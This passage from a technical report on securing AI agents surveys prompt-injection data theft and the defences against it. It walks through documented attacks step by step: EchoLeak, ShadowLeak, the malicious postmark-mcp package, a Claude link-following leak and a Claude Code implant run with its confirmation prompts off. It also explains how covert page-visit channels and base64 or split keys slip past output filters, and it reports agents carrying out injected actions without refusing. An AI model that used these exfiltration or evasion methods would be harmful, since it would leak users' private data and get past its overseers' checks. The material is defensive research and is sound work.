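These rows show results for Claude Code. In the plain-language design, a planner on the service's side converts each question into one of a fixed set of intentions and fills in typed fields, such as a date or an order number. Text that fits no field never reaches the application. The interface stopped 24 of the 44 attacks, and Claude Code failed to carry out three more that a script could complete through the interface. But the interface also did not support 27 of the 50 legitimate workflows, so much of the apparent safety came from removing functions.

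Yang and Hu identified 21 workflows that all three designs supported, which corresponded to 17 of the vulnerabilities. The plain-language design left 9 of these exploitable, while the other two left 16 and 15. In six of the eight attacks that failed with the plain-language design, the request reached the right function but the planner dropped the harmful value. In the other two, Claude Code failed to carry out an attack that the interface allowed. Typed fields can thus block an attack while keeping the legitimate function available. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison covered only 17 cases and used a planner that the researchers built themselves.

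The choice of agent mattered much less. With the business-task design, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build left between 38 and 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities exploitable. No attack failed because an agent refused it. The two attacks lost with Grok Build failed because of malformed or abandoned calls, and it made similar errors in legitimate work. The agents ran with their default instructions, and the test software approved every tool call because the attacker was the person who would normally approve them. Relying on the agent to reject bad requests would have given a service almost no protection.

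One agent completed an attack that its user had only partly described. An online shop's training application had a fault that let a customer claim a refund without returning the goods. The user asked only for the final step, which fails by itself. The agent first looked up the order and started the return, and the shop credited the money. Each call was an ordinary operation, so to stop the attack the service would have had to check the whole sequence against its refund rules.

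Limits on operations and arguments should constrain both a malicious user's agent and a hijacked agent, because the service receives the same kind of request from each. This is an inference from the design, and Yang and Hu did not test it. The benefit also depends on the service. They conclude that the application must still check who may do what to which record, even when an argument looks valid.

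The same approach can protect the agent from the service. If the carrier offered a tracking tool that returned only one of eight fixed statuses and a date, the tool could not return a false customs notice with a payment link. But the assistant could not explain an unusual delay that matched none of the eight statuses, and a dishonest carrier could still report a lost parcel as delivered.

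## How data leaves through an agent's outputs

A tracking tool that returned only statuses from a fixed list would keep the carrier's web page from misleading the support assistant, but strangers could still email the assistant. They can steal data this way only if the assistant can send information back to them, and it usually has more ways to do that than its owner realizes.

### Three conditions for a leak

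To steal data through an agent, an attacker who can only write to it needs the agent to have access to private data, read material that outsiders can write, and be able to send information somewhere the attacker can see. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argues that an agent with all three abilities is vulnerable to data theft because models follow instructions in whatever they read.

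The support assistant meets all three conditions. Suppose a stranger's mail tells it to look up another customer and pass on her home address. The company can stop this leak by removing any one condition:

- It can take away the private data. The assistant then answers general questions about deliveries, without access to the database or to other people's mail. The injection may still work on the model, but there is no address to send.
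- It can keep out the outside text. A clerk reads each mail and gives the assistant only an order number, and the assistant no longer opens web pages. The stranger's words never reach the model.
- It can close the way out. The assistant only drafts replies, which a clerk sees as plain text and either sends or discards. The draft may contain the wrong customer's address, but it stays inside the company unless the clerk sends it.

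The first change leaves the assistant unable to find a parcel, and the other two return much of the work to the clerk. A milder version of the first change is to use a token that permits lookups of only the sender's record.

Outside text can be hard to keep away from an agent because it travels between systems. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which a support email became a ticket in Jira, a tracker for internal tasks. A developer's coding agent read the ticket and sent a secret from the code to an outside site. Cursor, which makes the coding agent, recommended connecting only to servers with trusted content. A company that turns customer email into tickets could follow that advice only by disconnecting its tracker from the agent.

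Most vendors have instead blocked the route the data took. Willison lists 14 flaws of this kind in products from ChatGPT to Slack between April 2023 and February 2025, and reports that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually in this way. Each fix protects a single product, but an owner who combines tools from several MCP servers may recreate the three conditions without any vendor noticing.

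An agent that lacks any one of the conditions cannot leak data in this way, even if its model follows every injection. If all the conditions are met, a model that resists most injections makes theft rarer but still possible.

### Where the data can go

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists images, clickable links, tool calls and covert channels as techniques that researchers have used to extract data. The table groups the main routes by the part of the system that sends the data.

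| Channel | What carries the data | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and links in a displayed answer | The address that the user's browser requests | Whoever runs the server at that address |
| Tool calls that write to a shared place | The call's arguments, such as a text or a recipient | Everyone with access to that place |
| Direct network requests | The address or body of a request from the agent's own software | Whoever runs the destination |
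| Services that the agent needs | Files or notes stored in an account there | Whoever holds the account's credentials |

### Images that load by themselves

Many programs display a model's answer as formatted text and load any images it contains. The program requests each image from its web address, so the server's operator receives any private data the model has written into that address, even if no image exists there. A link can leak data the same way, but only if someone clicks it.

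EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an image. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving mail, files and chat messages from their organization. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can send its users mail. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team at Aim Security exploited this:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long mail that covers many ordinary office topics. Its instructions appear to address the human reader and never mention AI, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injections lets it through.
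2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of these topics, and Copilot retrieves the mail along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context, and adds an image to its answer with that information in the address.
4. Copilot normally removes outside images and links, but its filter does not recognize the less common notation that the mail asks for.
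5. The browser may load images only from a list of approved domains. The image's address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service on the list, which contacts the attacker's server on the browser's behalf and passes on the data.

An early version of the team's attack needed the employee to click a link, a later one needed her to accept an invitation to an outside website, and the final one needed her only to ask Copilot an ordinary question. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image.

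According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published it on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft's changes included removing images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

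Similar leaks appeared in Microsoft's products after the fix. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of later flaws in Copilot, describes how data could also leave through previews of HTML, the code of web pages, a flaw Microsoft has since patched. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Copilot Cowork, which could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, loading its images from outside servers could send those servers links to the user's files. The support assistant could have the same problem if the clerk's screen loaded the images in a draft, because the data would leave before the clerk decided whether to send the draft.

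Lists of approved domains have failed in other ways. Willison describes an attack on the mail program Superhuman, whose list included docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on the same domain and saves data submitted in a form's URL, so an attacker could collect the contents of other emails in their own form. Superhuman issued a fix. Salesforce's list contained an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data from Salesforce's agent. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted addresses.

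### Tool calls that write where others can read

An agent can leak data through the arguments of its tool calls. For example, a prompt injection can make it paste private code into a public issue or add a recipient to an email. The postmark-mcp package leaked data through code inside the tool itself, without deceiving the model.

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. A developer copied the code of its MCP server and published the copy as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025.

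The agent behaved normally when it asked the tool to write to one customer, and the tool sent the message and returned the usual confirmation. The tool added the extra recipient after the model had written its call, so an owner would have had to look in the mail service's logs to find it.

The attack did not need the second of the three conditions, because the hostile material was code that the owner had installed. Pinning the tool's definition would probably not have helped, because according to Koi only that one line of code changed. A company that stayed on a fixed version of the package and reviewed each update might have noticed the line.

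Unlike EchoLeak, this attack hit real users, but its extent is uncertain. Koi, which sells software that screens such packages, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It calls this a guess, based on the assumption that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use at about 300 organizations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, so 1,500 a week can hardly have been a steady rate. Neither download figure measures how many people installed the malicious version.

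The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed on users' machines kept sending mail to him. Postmark said it was not involved and that its own service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their mail logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by mail.

### Requests from the agent's own software

An agent that can open web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests, even if no one displays its answer. The approved-domain list in EchoLeak applied to the employee's browser, so it would not restrict requests that the agent's software sends from elsewhere.

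*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes such an attack, called ShadowLeak, on Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. The researchers connected the agent to a Gmail account and sent that account an email containing visually hidden instructions. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and opened a web address that contained the data. The request came from the provider's systems, so the user's browser and the security software on company machines might have no record of it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests, but those tests give little indication of how often attackers succeed in practice.

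Anthropic tried to prevent such leaks in Claude by restricting which addresses its web_fetch tool could open. The tool accepted addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, but not ones the model composed. It also accepted links on pages it had already fetched, and Willison describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited this in 2026. Paul's website told Claude to find the user's profile letter by letter and offered a link for each letter. The sequence of pages Claude opened spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memory of earlier conversations.

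Anthropic said it had already identified the problem, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Willison reports no thefts by this route. Anthropic's documentation had listed the permission in September 2025 and warned that some risk of leaks remained.

### Services the agent has to reach

An agent that runs on a company's machine has to contact its model provider, so any list of permitted destinations will normally include the provider's address. Providers also store customers' files and notes at that address. The list therefore allows uploads to the provider, and anyone with the credentials for the receiving account can download the data.

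The attacker can supply the account that receives the data. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a malicious document made Claude save private data to a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's API key. Anthropic confirmed on 30 October 2025 that such flaws are within the scope of its reporting programme and that the report should not have been closed. Less than three months later, Willison described how the security company PromptArmor had demonstrated the same route in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Claude Cowork could contact only listed domains, but Anthropic's API was one of them.

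Darktrace, which sells network monitoring, tested a version that uses the victim's own credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the laboratory test, which started with the attacker already in control of a developer's machine and the Claude credentials stored there. A small program repeatedly started Claude Code with its confirmation prompts switched off.

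The attacker and the agent communicated through a memory store, a set of text files in which agents keep notes between sessions. The agent used one file to report that it was running, read its jobs from a second and wrote its results to a third. Over nine jobs written in plain English, the agent explored a simulated company network, got into an employee's account, downloaded a 1 GB file and uploaded it in three pieces through Anthropic's file service. After setup, every job and result travelled through the address that Claude Code contacts anyway.

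Since the attacker already controlled the machine, the test mainly shows how the technique could hide a theft. A thief with that access could have sent the file out in other ways, but the destination might have looked suspicious. Darktrace has not seen the technique in real attacks. It told Anthropic about the test as a courtesy, and there was no vulnerability to patch. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform, though its chief AI officer, Tim Bazalgette, notes that OpenAI has a similar file upload feature.

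Bazalgette recommends OAuth where the platform supports it, because OAuth credentials, unlike a standard Anthropic API key, do not give access to memory stores. Otherwise, he advises using short-lived keys with a narrow scope. He also suggests watching for coding agents that move unusual amounts of data to or from their provider.

### How much a narrow channel can carry

Suppose the company restricts the assistant's browser to a list of exact pages. The model can no longer write data into an address, but it still chooses which page to open, and an attacker who sees the choice learns something from it. Choosing one of N pages conveys log₂ N bits, so sending K bits takes

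⌈K / log₂ N⌉ fetches,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,024 pages, each fetch conveys 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An API key with 160 random bits therefore takes 16 fetches. The attacker numbers the pages from 0 to 1,023, and the injected instructions tell the agent to split the key into 16 blocks of 10 bits and open the page that matches each block. The order of the visits spells out the key.

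| Pages on the list | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a 160-bit key | Fetches for a 1 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 160 | 8 billion |
| 32 | 5 | 32 | 1.6 billion |
| 1,024 | 10 | 16 | 800 million |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 8 | 400 million |

If the site allows 10 requests at once and 10 more per minute, as the carrier does, the assistant can send the key through the 1,024 pages in 36 seconds. Sending the file would take about 152 years. A list of exact pages therefore protects large files well but does little to protect a key. It also does little to protect a customer's name and address, since 60 characters at 5 bits each take only 30 fetches.

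A list of permitted domains is much weaker if the rest of the address is unrestricted. With 64 possible symbols, each character carries 6 bits, so the whole key fits into 27 characters of a single address.

The attacker also has to observe the visits, for instance by running one of the listed sites or reading its logs. An attacker who can see only public counts of how often each page was opened doesn't learn the order of the visits, so 16 visits convey about 116 bits instead of 160. Conveying all 160 bits would then take 24 visits, and more if other people's visits add noise to the counts.

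The formula assumes that the model encodes the data without mistakes and follows the instructions to the end. A model may make errors when it converts a key into page numbers, although an agent that can run code would not have this problem. Paul's website avoided the conversion by offering a link for each of the 26 letters, so each choice conveys at most 4.7 bits.

A single permitted action can leak data if an outsider can tell whether it happened. Microsoft notes that an agent can reveal one bit by calling a tool or not calling it. Leaking a 160-bit key this way would take 160 decisions.

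The company could limit the number of fetches in each task. With five fetches among 1,024 pages, a task can reveal at most 50 bits, which leaves 110 bits of the key unknown, too many to guess. But an attacker who sends four emails could collect the whole key in pieces. Changing the key between emails would leave the attacker with pieces of different keys, but it wouldn't protect a customer's home address, which stays the same.

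## Filtering and restricting what an agent sends out

A company can inspect what its agent sends and block anything suspicious, or it can restrict where the agent may send data, regardless of content. Inspection is easier to add to an existing agent, but it fails when an attacker can disguise the data. For example, an attacker can collect a key in pieces over several emails because no single piece looks like a leak.

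### Searching for known secrets

The simplest output filter can check each outgoing message against a list of the company's own secrets, or search it for strings that have the format of a key. Matching against a list rarely raises a false alarm, because a long random string does not turn up in a message by accident. Format rules also find keys missing from the list. Neither method helps much with a customer's home address, which belongs only in replies to that customer.

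In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets into the standing instructions of an application that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second model attacked the application for up to 500 rounds of ten messages, refining its wording after each round. All five defences that relied on a model's judgement failed, after 39 to 277 rounds. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any answer containing text from those instructions, prevented every leak in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

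The zero partly reflects how the researchers counted leaks. They searched the answers for the exact characters of each secret, much as the filter did, so an altered secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

A secret is easy to disguise from a filter that searches for it. Base64, a common way to write data in a limited set of characters, turns a key into a string that shares no recognizable part with the original, and anyone can reverse it. A filter can decode common formats before it searches, but an agent that can run code can use a transformation the filter's designer did not expect. Splitting the key into small pieces also gets it past the filter, because a filter that flagged every two-character fragment would block almost every message. An attacker can also read the key from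 the order in which the agent opens permitted pages, so that no part of it appears in any message.

A classifier is a model trained to recognize sensitive or suspicious text. It can catch some of what fixed patterns miss, such as a paraphrased document, but it raises more false alarms.

### Planting fake secrets

A canary is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to send, so its appearance in an output reveals a leak. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate how much protection canaries give. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k canaries, and an attacker extracts one at random. The probability of detection is

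P = (1 − β) × k / (m + k),

where β is the share of leaked canaries that the detector misses. With one real key, nine canaries and β = 1%, P is about 89%.

The formula assumes that the attacker cannot tell the fakes from the real key. If a configuration file labels one string as the database key, the attacker will take that one and P falls to zero. Chauhan and Revankar generate canaries that resemble real keys character by character. Their prototype keeps the real credentials in the software that runs the tools, much as a broker does. The model sees only canaries, so m is 0 and canaries are all an attacker can extract.

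The detector must still recognize the canary in what the agent sends out. In one test, searching the model's text for canaries caught 30% of attacks not used in training, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

### Detecting a leak before the model writes it

The prototype's second component does not depend on the form in which a secret leaves. It examines the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The method works as follows:

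1. The researchers run 500 harmless prompts and record the activations in the later layers of the model, at the point where it has read everything but written nothing.
2. For each new prompt, the software measures how far the activations at that point deviate from the harmless average.
3. A small neural network combines the deviations from the different layers and decides whether to raise an alarm. If it does, the software can stop the model before it writes a word.

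For one layer, the deviation is

D = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² ),

where zᵢ is the i-th activation, μᵢ its average over the harmless prompts and σᵢ² its variance, apart from a small stabilizing term. The software reads activations at the end of the prompt because these models process text from left to right. The activations at the key's own position cannot reflect a malicious request that comes later.

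Chauhan and Revankar drew attacks from four public collections, including AgentDojo, and wrote a separate set that asked for secrets in altered forms. They used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the activation detector had an AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Four detectors that read the model's output scored between 0.73 and 0.90.

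The table shows how the components performed on the main set of single-message attacks.

| Components in use | Attacks detected | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for canaries in the text | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Everything except the activation detector | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Activation detector alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Whole prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

A company that uses a model through a provider's API has no access to its activations and would be limited to the second row. The setting was also favourable because the researchers knew where in the context the credentials were. They describe the results as preliminary and ask for independent replication.

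### Adding up small leaks

The third component tries to detect a secret that leaks a little at a time. After each reply, a small network compares how well the reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 decoys. The reply gets a higher score, measured in bits, if it fits the real secret better than the decoys. The software adds up the scores over the conversation and blocks the reply when the total reaches a budget.

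Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. With a budget of 10 bits, the monitor detected 90% of the attacks, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless conversations. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and a canary search detected 6%.

The score for one reply cannot exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, so the total needs at least three replies to reach 10 bits. The monitor missed the conversations in which the attacker leaked data early and stopped. Its total is an estimate, and the true leakage may be higher. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new conversation, as a stranger would by sending the support assistant several separate emails.

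The prototype's largest gap is that it does not cover credentials passed in tool-call arguments, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe structural blind spot. The support assistant sends mail and opens web pages through tool calls, so the tested version would not cover its main ways of sending data out. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the canary search and the leakage estimate to the arguments before each call runs, but they have not tested this.

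### When almost every alert is false

Leaks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 outputs a day and 10 of them are leaks. A detector that catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would raise about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

If p is the share of outputs that are leaks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

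pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

A perfect detection rate would add only 0.1 true alerts a day, so any improvement has to come from f.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

To show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, but Chauhan and Revankar used 1,000.

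If the company let software block every flagged message without review, it would stop 1% of legitimate output. That may be tolerable if the agent can try again, but an attacker's agent could try again too. Canaries largely avoid blocking legitimate output because hardly anything except a leak sets them off.

### Attacks that enter through one service and act through another

A detector can also screen what the agent reads for injections before they reach the model. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests such detectors with simulated versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Jira, Google Drive and the personnel system BambooHR. In each of 215 scenarios, a user makes a legitimate request, and the attacker controls only some of the text that a service returns. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a new injection for each run, with up to five attempts, and revises the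 text after feedback from a judging model.

The injections exploit details that the user's request doesn't specify. Some plant the attacker's link in the agent's answer, some change the recipient of a message, and others change its content. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update a customer note in Salesforce and email a summary to the account's owner. Text planted in the note gives another address for such summaries, and the agent sends the summary there. The user authorized both steps the attack relies on, reading the note in Salesforce and sending an email through Gmail.

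The table gives the attack success rates without any guard, counting partial successes.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 family (three models) | 63.7–72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 (three models) | 78.6–81.4% |

The rates are higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Haiku 4.5. They attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet to differences in safety training, but some of it must come from choosing scenarios where attacks worked on Haiku. In 92.1% of 178 attempts, a second judging model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the first on whether harm had occurred.

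Two further types of attack, which tried to make the agent change an extra field or call an extra tool, succeeded in at most 2% of cases on any model. In these scenarios the user had ruled out the extra step, for example by asking the agent to update only the description. Precise instructions are therefore an easy way to protect the agent, though they are less effective than a narrow token.

A separate set of 50 scenarios always places the injection in one service and the harmful action in another. Haiku 4.5, the only model tested on this set, carried out the attack in 34 scenarios (68%).

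#### How the guards compared

Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier, AgentRedGuard, on 660 injected tool responses and 3,070 harmless ones. The guard checks each tool response and withholds it if it looks like an attack, but it does not examine what the agent sends. The researchers compared it with four earlier guards on responses from four services left out of its training.

| Guard | Attacks detected (of 133) | Harmless responses flagged (of 110) |
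|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 0 |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 13 | 15 |
| AgentRedGuard | 132 | 0 |

The earlier guards did badly partly because their developers had not trained them on injections in tool responses. AgentRedGuard detected fewer attacks the more they differed from its training data. It caught 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4 mini, 90% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash, and 88.2% of injected responses in scenarios that span two services.

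The researchers also replayed attacks that had worked at least once, with and without the guard. The guard reduced the success rate from between 86% and 88% to about 11% on each of three models. The check took about 39 milliseconds per response.

Both researchers work at StackOne, the company behind the guard. By their description, the guard recognizes recurring surface features, such as wording that imitates an audit log, and the replayed attacks did not try to avoid them. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%.

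Detection-based defences have generally performed poorly against attackers who adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed all eight published defences tested, with success rates above 50%.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that classifiers usually miss fully developed injections, which resemble the deception people use on one another. Recognizing one requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore advises designers to limit what a deceived agent can do.

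### Restricting destinations

Egress control limits which outside destinations a system may send data to. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so disguising the data doesn't help the attacker. For the support assistant, a list could permit only the database, the mail service and the carrier's website, and a token tied to the customer's address could restrict whom it can email.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Redirects can send an approved request on to an attacker's server, and a strict list blocks much of the ordinary web, which leads to constant warnings. Software can reduce the redirect problem by checking every address in the chain. That would not help when the permitted site itself stores data for anyone, as in the attacks through Google Forms and the model provider's file service.

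OpenAI instead checks the exact address an agent wants to open against an index of public web addresses gathered by a crawler. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it found is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The agent may automatically open any address in the index. For other addresses, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

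OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. An attacker whose own pages are in the index could in principle still infer data from the order in which an agent visits them. OpenAI's post includes no figures on how often the check stops leaks or interrupts legitimate work.

The check works better for an agent that reads public articles than for the support assistant. Each parcel may have its own tracking address, which a public index would not contain, so the assistant could trigger a warning for every customer. The company could instead have ordinary code build the address from the order number in the database, so that the model doesn't choose any part of it.

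OpenAI's second post describes a related safeguard, Safe Url, which tries to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it does, it blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. This comes closer to checking what matters, which is whether the recipient is allowed to have the information.

### Tracking where data came from

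Information-flow control attaches labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of labels. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it, for example as a set of people.

Data derived from several sources inherits their restrictions. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result:

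readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), if z derives from x and y.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that cover most practical cases. Under the trusted-action rule, an agent may take a consequential step only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Under the permitted-flow rule, it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Each call to a tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one rule, or the software blocks it or refers it to a person.

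Suppose the company lets its staff and the customer read the customer's record and emails, and treats the tracking page as public. The permitted-flow rule then gives these results.

| Reply | Sources | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel status, to the customer | Her email, her record, tracking page | Staff, customer | Sent |
| The customer's address, to a stranger | His email, her record | Staff | Held |
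| False customs notice, to the customer | Her email, her record, falsified tracking page | Staff, customer | Sent |

The second reply fails even if the injection completely deceives the model. Encoding the address would not help, because the label does not depend on how the data looks. The false notice passes because it contains only information the customer is allowed to read. A refund would fall under the trusted-action rule, so a refund prompted by a customer's email would need a person's approval.

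#### CaMeL and FIDES

If the model reads one stranger's email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this with a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls.
2. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
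3. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and extract something from it, such as an order number.
4. The planner passes variables on to other tools, and the software checks their labels before each call.

The variables resemble the placeholders that some agents use for passwords, but here the software also checks where the contents may go.

In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so the agent can't carry out a request such as "do what is on the list in this email". FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and later consequential steps need approval. Kolluri and colleagues report that the 2025 systems reduce AgentDojo task completion by up to 30%.

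There is less evidence for what the policies themselves add. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies switched off, so the test could not show any benefit from the policies.

#### A 2026 successor

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the reported loss comes from an uneven comparison. Earlier studies compared protected agents working without human help to unprotected agents whose risky actions a person would have to approve in practice. The researchers therefore count both the tasks an agent completes and the approvals it needs.

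Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and rules so it can look for a plan that complies. The planner must explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each job separately.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The approvals are totals over all the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five repetitions.

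| Agent | Tasks completed with approvals | Tasks completed without any | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every consequential step | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks without any human approvals as the unlabelled agent did with 52. Refusing all human help still lowered task completion by about seven percentage points, from 80.0% to 72.7%.

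The drop in completed tasks depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, the unlabelled agent completed 72.2% of tasks with approvals, compared with 56.3% for FIDES and 61.4% for Prudentia. Prudentia's longer instructions and planning steps also make it more expensive. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the type of work, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels.

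On WASP, a benchmark of injections on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks only involved commenting or voting on a post, so the agent never had to open a variable.

The guarantees depend on the company labeling its data correctly and on the user and the tools being trustworthy. The threat model excludes poisoned tool descriptions and tools like postmark-mcp that copy mail after the check. The experiments also assume that people reject every malicious request. An endorsement saves nine approvals, but a user who endorses a malicious email marks its instructions as trusted and has nine fewer chances to notice the mistake.

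#### Labels that spread

Labels accumulate as an agent works. If the support assistant handles two customers in one conversation, text based on both customers' records may go only to staff, because only they can read both. The software would then hold back every later reply. Security researchers call this label creep. The company can avoid much of it by starting a fresh context for each customer.

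In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much such design choices help when several agents share the work. They simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without a language model, and measured the fraction of calls that ran under a sensitive label. This fraction is a proxy for lost work, because a strict policy might block those calls.

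Labels spread most when agents had to pass data through intermediaries. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through one central agent put about 5 percentage points more calls under the sensitive label than letting agents exchange data directly. But direct exchange creates more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement stopped it entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to lower a label.

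Another approach is to attach fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, and significantly more than six of them. It kept the labels on almost all the inputs behind attacks, and no attack got past the integrity policy. But an estimate can miss an influence, so this approach gives up part of the guarantee that strict labels provide.

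Data tracking can also help after a leak. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that uses an agent's records to reconstruct which sources influenced which outgoing calls, even across sessions. On 400 scenarios, it achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, but its developers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it targets, which favours it. NeuroTaint works only on past activity, so it could help the company find out which customers' data had left, but it could not have stopped the reply.
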